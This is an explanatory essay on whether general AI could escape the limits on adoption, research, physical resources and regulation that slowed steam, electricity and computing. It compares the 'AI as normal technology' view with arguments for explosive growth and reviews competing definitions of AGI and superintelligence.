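# Whether general AI can escape the limits of past technologies

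## The limits on past technologies and the claim that AI is an exception

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these criteria in 1995, according to The Economist's *The AI boom*. The usual examples are steam power, electricity and computing, each of which greatly changed the economy over decades. Some economists and computer scientists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to follow the same course. Others expect it to be an exception, because a machine that can do what people do could also do the work that held the earlier technologies back.

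The electric factory is the standard case. In a steam-driven factory, one large engine turned gears and belts that carried power through the whole building. At first, owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric one, which did not work well. The gains came after firms realized they could send power to machines wherever they stood, laid out the floor around the assembly line, and changed how they trained, hired and dismissed workers. This took about 40 years, according to *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote by Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

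A firm that bought electric motors still needed people to redesign the factory, and Narayanan thinks the same would be true of a firm that buys human-level AI. People now describe AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as "drop-in replacements" for workers, but putting electric motors into old factories without redesigning them is what failed with electricity. The obvious reply is that a motor cannot redesign a factory, while a system with the abilities of an engineer and a manager perhaps could.

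### From invention to diffusion

Both sides distinguish three stages. Invention is making a new method, innovation is turning it into usable products, and diffusion is its spread through firms and society. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Building the next version of a large language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

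Narayanan divides the last stage into early adoption, when people try the products, and adaptation, when organisations restructure themselves around them. Adaptation is the slowest part. He claims that it takes decades and has hardly begun even among programmers, who took up AI early. He guesses that if AI could write very large programs without serious faults, each firm might have software made for itself, and separate software companies might disappear.

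The stages also feed back into one another. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that slow adoption also slows innovation, because AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. His example is the self-driving car. Better cars could drive on more kinds of road and collect better data, which improved them further. But safety limited how much each round could grow, and the process took over two decades.

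### Six limits

The arguments about past technologies, and about whether AI will repeat their history, come down to six limits.

1. Work the technology cannot do: some tasks still need people, and those tasks hold back the total however cheap the rest becomes.
2. Time to adopt: firms and institutions need years to learn what a technology is good for and to reorganise around it.
3. Research that gets harder: each further improvement tends to take more research effort than the one before.
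4. Physical time and resources: buildings, experiments and supply chains take time, and land, energy and minerals are finite.
5. The unpredictability of the world: some events are hard to foresee however much thinking goes into the attempt.
6. Deliberate restraint by law or choice: people forbid or decline some uses of a technology that would work.

Unpredictability is probably the least familiar of these limits. Prospect reports that Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect AI to stay bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as political revolutions. They also cite a scenario of AI's development up to 2026, written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster on the other side of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that its predictions about the technology were eerily accurate but those about social effects were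 mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, and a machine may be able to foresee more than a person could.

Restraint can come from regulators, who can demand proof of safety before a hospital uses a device, or from people who want a human to make the decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* calls the second kind "moral limits", meaning tasks for which people think moral judgement needs a human in the loop. It also considers how far these limits will last as AI improves.

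Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI lie outside the AI systems themselves, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. How far this is true depends on the limit. Better AI shrinks the list of tasks that AI cannot do, more or less by definition, but it does not repeal laws or make concrete set faster. The less clear cases are the time adoption takes, the growing difficulty of research, and unpredictability. A large supply of cheap, competent thinking should help with all three, but the two sides disagree about how much.

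### The exception claim

The exception claim is that AI able to do what people do would not be subject to these limits. The argument for it has four premises.

1. AI can do every task that people do.
2. It can therefore supply the complements that earlier technologies lacked (the other things a technology needs before it pays off, such as new layouts, trained staff and follow-on inventions).
3. Its owners can copy it and speed it up.
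4. No remaining limit binds soon.

In *Taking AGI Literally*, Tom Cunningham (2026) interprets the first premise in its strongest form. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do every task any human can do, including esoteric skills and, through a robot, physical work. Most writers use a weaker definition. When someone points to a bottleneck, a task or input that limits the whole output, Cunningham replies that if some job still needs a person, AGI has not arrived yet. This reply is valid, but it depends almost entirely on premise 1. An economist who expects human bottlenecks to last for fifty years may disagree with Cunningham only about when AGI will arrive, not about the world after it. Writers who define "AGI" as a system that does most tasks cannot use Cunningham's reply.

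Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) illustrates the second premise with a thought experiment. Suppose someone builds a billion excellent laptops and gives them to the workers who would gain most. Output rises, but a second billion helps less, and after ten billion the next billion makes little difference, because each laptop needs a worker and the number of workers is limited. Now suppose the builder can also make AI systems that do whatever a person could do with a laptop. The shortage of workers would disappear, and additional machines might keep raising output far beyond the earlier limit. For this to happen, Davidson states, the AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. Buyers of electric motors still had to find people to do this work.

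The "therefore" in premise 2 doesn't fully follow, though, because the electric factory lacked consent as well as labour. Narayanan's list includes new labour laws, and an AI with the skills of a good lawyer can draft a statute but has no power to pass one. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI needs less reorganisation than earlier machines did because it is general and in some ways resembles a person, so a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal. The paper also argues that sufficiently capable AI could help persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. The first argument fits AI as an assistant better than AI as a replacement for the whole office. The second assumes that AI is already very capable and that officials are willing to listen to it.

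AI differs most plainly from people on premise 3. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI*, a post on the AI Impacts blog, observes that until lately nearly all useful thinking came from human brains, which made it slow to scale up and expensive to use. People could create a new agent with goals of its own only by having a child, whereas developers can start new AI agents trivially. Davidson connects this to the long history of growth. On one account, growth sped up for thousands of years because new ideas fed more people and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop ended around 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as they grew wealthier. AI could restart it, with more ideas leading to more AI systems and those to more ideas. Davidson adds that many economists instead explain the acceleration by a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, which would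 give less reason to expect a repeat. Copies of an AI also need chips and electricity to run, so physical resources limit how far even this premise holds.

The fourth premise depends heavily on the word "soon". Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually stop growth, but denies that anything else on the list would stop it early. He argues that slow adoption matters less if the economy's potential output keeps doubling while firms catch up. To stop growth, regulation would have to hold output further and further below that potential, and the reward for evading it would keep growing. A preference for goods made by people would change who earns what, but the output of everything else would still rise.

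Narayanan and Kapoor point to a different obstacle, the burden of experiments on people and organisations, from drug testing to economic policy. They argue that societies will not and should not let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars would then have taken two decades because those systems needed so much data to learn, a weakness that later systems may not share. This is a fair answer about driving but less convincing about drug trials, where most of the time is spent waiting for patients' bodies to respond, and a cleverer researcher could not avoid much of that wait.

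Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Conceptual analysis bears on premise 1, since "every task" means little until someone says which tasks and to what standard. So do tests and experiments, because they measure coverage, the share of the tasks in a piece of work that AI can do without a person. History shows which complements earlier technologies lacked and how long firms took to build them, which is evidence on premise 2 and, by analogy, on premise 4. Company records come closest to direct evidence on premise 3, where AI developers use their own systems to speed up research. Economic theory mostly takes AI's abilities as given and works out how much a remaining bottleneck would matter, which bears on premise 4. Forecasts combine all four premises with a judgement about dates, so they rarely show on their own which premise the forecaster doubts.

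### The two sides

Narayanan and Kapoor made the case for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Normal technologies, in their sense, include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict the foreseeable future, and to prescribe that people treat AI as a tool and stay in control of it. They expect transformative effects to take decades, because methods, applications and adoption each advance at their own pace. They offer this as the median outcome, without probabilities, and do not try to look beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than today. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when someone could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. In their later guide, they reduce the thesis to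 the claim that a long causal chain connects better AI to its effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They call this a very weak claim, and it is too weak to show by itself that the effects will take decades, since a chain with many steps can still move fast. That prediction rests on the historical record and on the judgement that AI resembles past technologies.

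People who expect AI to break with the past make different claims. Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, argues only about what would happen if AGI existed. Davidson thinks explosive growth is plausible and gives it a modest probability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that AI able to automate AI research would set off intense feedback loops. On this view, AI initially needs only to be able to build better AI, and the resulting systems can do the rest. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects it within two to ten years and calls it their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) sums up the strongest version as three beliefs: self-improvement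 within a few years, then systems far beyond the most capable people at virtually every cognitive task, then a transformation of the world very shortly afterwards. He is sceptical of this version, but thinks the best objections challenge its speed and scale rather than its direction.

Narayanan has since qualified his position. He said in the July 2026 keynote that his framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and he named recursive self-improvement as one possible cause. In September 2025 he and Kapoor had written that their thesis held even if AI could improve itself, because so many of the limits are external. He now concedes more, though less than it might seem, since he argued in the same talk that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The word "discontinuity" is also ambiguous. AI Futures Project say that their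 own model contains no discontinuities, only growth that becomes very fast, and they compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still no place to ski. Self-improvement of that kind might break the framework without the sudden change that Narayanan's phrase suggests.

### Three questions that run together

Much of the debate confuses whether AI could ever do all human work with how soon it might and what would follow if it did. Davidson separates these questions more clearly than most. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would drive explosive growth this century, meaning world output growing by 30 per cent a year. He reached this figure roughly by multiplying a more than 30 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth then follows. Someone could reject either number and accept the other.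 Cunningham also treats "we'll never have AGI" as a separate question from his own, and does not try to answer it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and its human authors checked, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when people put it into wide use, and when society measurably changes. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The gap between such dates was long for electricity, but the report warns against assuming the same gap for AI, since software can reach users almost at once through the cloud and a capable enough system might help with its own deployment.

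Economists who expect modest effects from AI are often answering a narrower question than whether it is an exception. Cunningham (2025) complained that two prominent academic forecasts, by Daron Acemoglu and by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, put AI's contribution at 0.06 and 1 per cent a year by assuming that AI gets no better than it already is. Whether or not these are good estimates for existing systems, they do not address what would happen if AI could do everything that people do. Charles Jones, however, does disagree with people who expect a break from the past soon. His argument, which appears in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), accepts that AI's abilities have grown very rapidly and will continue to, but he still expects only a modest addition to growth in the medium term.

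## What "general" would need to mean

People who call an AI system "general" may mean any of three things. Breadth is the ability to do many kinds of task. Learning is the ability to pick up new tasks on the job, without more training from the developers. Completeness is the ability to do every step of some piece of work without a person. Most definitions of AGI require breadth and some require learning. Hardly any require completeness, although the exception claim depends on it most. A company could therefore build a system that meets a respectable definition of AGI and find that most of the six limits still hold.

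### Definitions from the theory of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that an agent can act on and get rewards from, such as a game, a puzzle or a job. The intelligence of an agent is then

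Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives the probability of each next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of what the agent sees next and of the reward it gets.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
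- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

The weights are there because nobody can average evenly over an infinite list of environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations. Most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that only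 remembers which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Proving that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those may run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will stop. The list of environments is also infinite, so a practical test could only sample it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

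A system with a very high score could presumably do much of the work that earlier machines could not. But the agent and the environment take turns, so the score does not depend on how much electricity the agent uses or how long it thinks. In principle, it could take a century over each move and still score well. Even a perfect agent can also fail because of something it had no way to foresee. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and offers them one at a time. Saying yes each time is the intelligent choice, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who accepts the thirteenth note.

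In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, and argued that tests of skill measure the wrong thing. His definition accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. Without these allowances, developers can make a system more skilled, and so seem more intelligent, just by giving it more data. A large enough lookup table, which matches each situation to the nearest one on record, could play any video game but would be useless for anything else. OpenAI trained its program Five on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. Within days of the program opening to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

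Chollet wrote this in 2019, before today's language models, and his low opinion of how well deep learning generalises was about the systems of that time. His distinction between skill and learning is less dated. A system that learned quickly could pick up a firm's habits as a new employee does, which should make adoption faster, and it could keep up as the work changed. But Chollet doesn't specify which tasks a system must be able to learn, so a system could learn office work very efficiently and never learn to weld.

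### Definitions from human ability and human work

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared AI systems with people using two scales, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the levels. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, defines AGI as the "Competent" level.

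The words "most" and "non-physical" in this scheme matter a good deal for the exception claim. If a system can do most tasks, the tasks it can't do may still delay the others. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives a version of the table in which a general system covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Such a system could reach the top level without being able to unload a lorry.

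The scheme also treats generality as a yes-or-no property. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* adds that generality alone would not change society. A system would also need the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, and it might lack some of them, for example because it costs too much to run.

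*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in the range and level of its thinking. The paper divides this into ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10 per cent, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI. In the paper's assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

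This unevenness is called jaggedness, and it means a system can be broad without being complete. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. They also warn that developers can hide a weak ability by relying on a strong one. For instance, a model that cannot store memories can reread a very long record of past work each time, but this is expensive and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated detail. Jaggedness also makes the term "human-level" misleading. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are far ahead of people in some respects and behind in others.

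The ten-ability test is more precise than most definitions, but Hendrycks and colleagues say that it does not directly predict automation. It excludes movement, touch and the specialist know-how that employers pay for, and it compares AI with one educated adult, whereas a firm draws on many adults with different training. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition leaves out independent action and does not state whether ability on request is enough. If a person has to tell the system what to do next, that step is not automated. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing tests miss parts of human thinking and make poor comparisons between AI and people, and it proposes a new list of abilities to test. Even a better list would still measure abilities rather than whether a whole job gets done.

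OpenAI's charter defines AGI by work rather than abilities, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" again means that a system could qualify without outperforming humans at all such work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that nobody could assess whether a system meets this definition, because evaluators would have to test it on an ever-growing list of tasks. The list also changes in response to AI. When a machine makes a task cheap, that task accounts for less of the economy's value and people move to other work, so the "most economically valuable work" may be different next decade.

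Cunningham's definition requires AGI to do "every task", without exception, but does not require it to exceed human ability. He stresses that his argument needs only more labour of the kind that people already supply, so it does not matter whether human intelligence is already near some ceiling. However, the definition does not include cost. A robot plumber that cost ten times as much as a human one would count towards Cunningham's AGI but would not ease the shortage of affordable plumbers.

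| Definition | What a system must do | Sense of "general" | Effect on the six limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Earn high reward across all computable environments, with simple ones counting most | Breadth and learning | Supplies much missing work in principle, with no guarantee about speed or cost |
| Chollet | Learn new skills from little experience within a stated range of tasks | Learning | Shortens adoption and reduces missing work over time, within that range |
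| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | Match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Breadth, with some learning | Supplies part of the missing work and leaves physical work to people |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities | Breadth, with learning as one ability | Supplies part of the missing work and leaves specialist and physical work open |
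| OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Breadth | Supplies most of the missing work, though the rest can still hold back the total |
| Cunningham | Do every task that any human can do, robots included | Completeness | Supplies all the missing work, including the labour for adoption and research, if it is cheap enough |

An AI that met any of these definitions would still be limited by physical time and resources, and by deliberate restraint. At most, it could help with unpredictability by providing more and better forecasters. The definitions differ mainly in how much of the missing work the AI could do, and therefore how much it could ease the limits on adoption and research.

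### A factory without people

An imaginary factory that makes bicycle brake levers shows why completeness matters. Someone has to find customers, order aluminium, lay out the floor, program and load the cutting machines, check the parts and clear jams. Someone also has to find out why a batch cracks, pay the suppliers and sign the safety papers.

Suppose the owner buys a broad AI system that does everything except load the machines, clear jams and sign papers. She saves a lot on wages, but to double her output she has to hire more people to load and clear. If she can't find them, the factory stops growing, much as it would for an owner who bought electric motors and still needed workers. While the last few tasks remain, the supply of people limits the factory, though how much depends on how easily she can replace those tasks with something else.

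Learning helps with a different problem, which is remembering what has happened in a particular factory. If a batch of levers cracks in May because a supplier changed its alloy in March, a worker who was there in March might remember the delivery. An AI that cannot store new memories would have to search the records, if anyone kept them. An AI that learned on the job would know the factory better each month and could train the next factory's system in an afternoon. That would speed up adaptation, the stage that Narayanan considers slowest, though the AI would still be unable to load the machines.

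Now suppose the system also controls robots that load, repair and clean. To open a second factory, the owner needs another building, more machines, more robots and another copy of the software, but she doesn't need to recruit or train anyone. Here AI supplies the complements that earlier technologies lacked, as the exception claim requires.

Completeness in this sense requires less than Cunningham's definition. The AI does not need to write poetry or care for children. It may not even need to do everything the human workers did, because redesigning the work can eliminate whole tasks. A factory without people needs no canteen or payroll, and the owner can choose parts that robots can grip easily.

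In other ways, the exception claim requires more. If the factory's aluminium supplier still depends on people, a labour shortage there leaves the factory short of metal. For the whole economy to escape such limits, automation has to cover the entire supply chain, back to the mines and the plants that build the robots. The law may also require a human to sign the safety papers, however capable the machine is. And the work keeps changing, so a system that could do every task today would fall behind unless it could also learn. The claim therefore requires AI to cover every necessary task in the main chains of production and research, and to learn enough to keep doing so as the work changes. Breadth is useful mainly because it helps AI achieve that coverage.

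One such chain might be complete well before the others. Hendrycks and colleagues use "Recursive AI" for a system that can do all AI research and development without human input, and note that some important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. AI research may be the easiest chain to complete because so much of it happens on computers. If so, the first serious test of the exception claim may come from a system that is far from general in other ways.

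### The circularity problem

Definitions of AGI tend either to assume that it would escape the limits of past technologies or to leave this unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more affordably than people and so makes human labour economically obsolete. If "AGI" means this, then it would escape the limits on labour by definition, but nobody could tell whether a new system qualified without waiting to see what happened to labour. Evaluators can apply a definition based on tests as soon as a system exists, but a perfect score on the ten abilities would not show that any firm could do without its staff.

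Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that AGI would not be a milestone. People care about AGI because of its supposed effects but have to define it by properties of the system. The two are only loosely connected, because the effects depend on what people build around the system and where they let it act. So Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone could meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect. They contrast this with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone because everyone could see the explosion and its use had immediate effects. An announcement of AGI would have neither feature. AI companies also have strong incentives to make the announcement early, and Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses and policymakers would have no reason to act on it. Firms would still have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and people would move to tasks that AI could not yet do.

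Some evidence supports this. Goldfeder and colleagues cite articles from 2023 and 2026 claiming that AI has already reached general or human-level intelligence. Whatever their merits, nobody could have used those articles to date an economic change.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that their argument works against most definitions of AGI but not against completeness. They assume that diffusion is slow because people have to develop the products, train the staff and reorganise the firms, and that displaced workers will have other tasks to move to. Cunningham's AGI could do all of that work itself and would leave no tasks for those workers. Other limits, such as law, physical time and trust, may well be enough to make such a system spread as slowly as electricity, but that needs a separate argument. It also doesn't matter much whether anyone notices when completeness arrives, because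 the factory owner's position changes once she no longer needs to hire.

Cunningham's definition only partly avoids the circularity. It describes an ability rather than an economic effect, so his conclusion also depends on assuming, in an economic model, that AI and human labour are interchangeable, which critics can question. However, no test could cover every task that any human can do. A more practical approach is to test one chain of work at a time. Goldfeder and colleagues mention a small example, the Coffee Test of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A larger test would be whether a system can run a given factory for a year with no person on site or on call. Researchers could run such a test before any effect on the economy appeared, and economists could then study what happened to output where systems passed.

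### Whether people are general

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). People are bad at chess, for example, he said, because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He used "general" to mean that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, much like a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory). He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the 747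 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun responded in a paper with Goldfeder and other colleagues. They deny confusing the two ideas and argue that people are neither general nor universal, because limited time, memory and attention let a person handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. People feel general, they say, because they can't see what they are missing.

They are probably right about the space of all possible problems, but hardly any of those problems are part of anyone's job. The exception claim compares AI with the people who staff factories, offices and laboratories. If those people are specialists, AI only has to cover their specialities. Hassabis's defence doesn't support the claim much, because it relies on "enough time". A system that needed a thousand years to learn to run a factory would be general in his sense, but it would not lift any limit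 soon.

LeCun's goal for the field is quite close to what the exception claim needs. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do and could also learn useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns. If it learned quickly and cheaply enough, it would soon reach completeness in every chain of work. So someone can accept everything LeCun says about the word and still believe the exception claim. His disagreement with people who expect AGI soon is about dates and methods. On the podcast he called forecasts of AGI within a year or two delusional, and he does not think language models will lead there.

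### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to these theorems, any two optimisation methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no real system could be good at everything computable, and that specialised systems will outperform general ones.

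The average in the theorems gives every possible problem the same weight, including the huge number that have no pattern to learn. If every continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 were equally likely, a person who guessed 10 would do no better than one who guessed 58. Chollet points out that the tasks that matter in our universe are not spread evenly, because the laws of physics make it a specialised environment. Legg and Hutter's measure also weights problems unevenly, so it has a best possible agent, AIXI, although no computer could run it. The theorems show that every learner has to make assumptions about its problems, but they don't rule out one system matching people at all human work, which is a small and highly structured part of all possible problems.

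A more practical argument for specialists concerns limited resources. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to beat a protein specialist at proteins. Their main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed to predict the shapes of proteins. They accept that training on many tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but say it does harm when the tasks compete for the same capacity.

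The exception claim could hold even if specialist systems always outperform general ones. A general agent that has to play chess can download a chess engine. Similarly, a collection of specialist systems could run the brake-lever factory if some part of the collection could choose between them, pass work along and notice when something had gone wrong. Goldfeder and colleagues expect engineers to design this coordination. If people also have to keep coordinating the systems, that work becomes the new bottleneck, and the collection is broad but not complete.

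### A ladder instead of a threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to think of generality as a ladder. According to Jotwell, their "ladder of generality" is the slow, messy progress that has to come before AGI, much of it made by people who build products and get others to adopt them. The history of computing illustrates the rungs. Engineers once built a separate machine for each kind of calculation. Later machines could run any program, but somebody had to write each one. Machine learning let developers supply examples instead of rules, and language models now accept requests in ordinary words. Each step reduced the human effort that a new task required, but no single step made computers general.

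Chollet also regards generality as a spectrum. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, likewise treat intelligence as a continuum, and they doubt that AGI would bring a single transformative step. They differ from Narayanan and Kapoor mainly on pace, since they take seriously the possibility of a series of transformative changes as AI speeds up science and technology. People who agree that generality is gradual can therefore still disagree about how quickly its effects will come.

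The ladder also changes how much the exception claim depends on completeness. Suppose a million people are available to run brake-lever factories. If each factory needs ten people, there can be at most 100,000 factories. If one person can look after ten factories, there can be ten million. The labour limit rises a long way before anyone reaches the top rung, so the claim needs human effort per factory to keep falling, but it doesn't need every human step to disappear. Effort may not keep falling if a step such as a legal signature on every batch takes the same amount of someone's time however capable the AI becomes.

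## What "superhuman" would need to mean

"Superhuman" is a comparison, so it means little without saying better than whom, at what, and by how much. A pocket calculator is better than everyone alive at long division, but it removed none of the six limits. The comparison could be with a median adult, the best living specialist or a company with thousands of staff, and any of them might have a computer to help. It could cover one task or nearly all of them. The possible margin depends on the task as well as the machine. No player can be much better than a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because a careful adult never loses, but in chess it was possible to play far better than the world champion.

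### Speed, number and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could exceed people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer, so it might have ideas that no number of ordinary minds would reach.

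Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) by what it achieves, so any of Bostrom's three forms could qualify. An ASI has to beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. It has to do this on virtually all tasks, which rules out AlphaFold and other systems that excel in one field. The imaginary experts are limited to the technology and textbooks of 2010 because better tools would make them more capable. If they could use whatever they invented along the way, they could build an ASI and let it finish the job, and no machine could ever meet the definition.

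Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an ASI working alone does as well as the same ASI with a large group of people helping. They set it aside because it might be a much stricter standard still, and because people would be needed anyway to direct an ASI towards results they find worthwhile. The rejected definition is closer to the exception claim, since people who add nothing to the output can't be a bottleneck. But it is still stricter than the claim requires. The owner of the brake-lever factory can accept an AI floor plan that a good engineer could improve slightly, as long as she doesn't have to hire one.

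### Why many copies might be enough

The high bar looks less remote when restated as an amount of labour. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of work, and the ASI has about one year to match it. Suppose an AI is exactly as good as one of those experts but thinks ten times as fast and runs for all 8,760 hours of the year. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so each copy of the AI would do about 44 years of human work annually. About 2,300 copies, none cleverer than the experts, would then match the whole group if the work divided neatly between them.

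So the exception claim may not require quality above human level. Fast copies would supply the extra labour that Cunningham's argument needs.

The copies have to match the people who do the work now, which in engineering or drug research means trained specialists. Genewein and colleagues use "human level" for the median adult, but a thousand median adults can't design a cutting machine, however quickly they think. Genewein and colleagues place a system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, somewhere between AGI and ASI, and add that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

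Copies of a single model also have a disadvantage: they might all overlook the same flaw, whereas ten thousand human experts have different training and disagree, so one of them may notice what the others missed. Developers can reduce this problem by giving copies different instructions or different training. Genewein and colleagues imagine markets of very diverse specialist systems as one possible form of an ASI. Nobody knows how much of the advantage of numbers would remain if the copies stayed alike.

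### What digital minds can do that people can't

Copying is probably the most important difference. A developer can duplicate an AI along with its memories, so once a system has learned to run one factory, its copies could be running fifty within a day. This eases the shortage of labour for work that other machines can't do. It also speeds up adoption, because training staff is a large part of reorganising a firm. Owners can also pause and restart copies, so they can use a team of AI engineers for a single afternoon.

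The cost of running copies has been falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. If that continued, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They caution that more advanced systems may need much more computing, and that in contests such as cyber-defence each side may spend whatever it saves on running more AI.

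Thinking faster helps with the growing difficulty of research. If each advance in a field takes ten times the effort of the last, researchers who think ten times as fast can keep up for a while. But faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for experiments. If a two-year project involves eighteen months of thinking and six months of waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would finish the thinking in under six days, but the project would still take a little over six months. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only four times as fast.

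Memory matters for both research and adoption. Current language models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. A newcomer to a mature science spends years learning what others have done, and a new manager spends months learning how a firm works. An AI with a large enough memory could skip much of this learning if someone has written the knowledge down.

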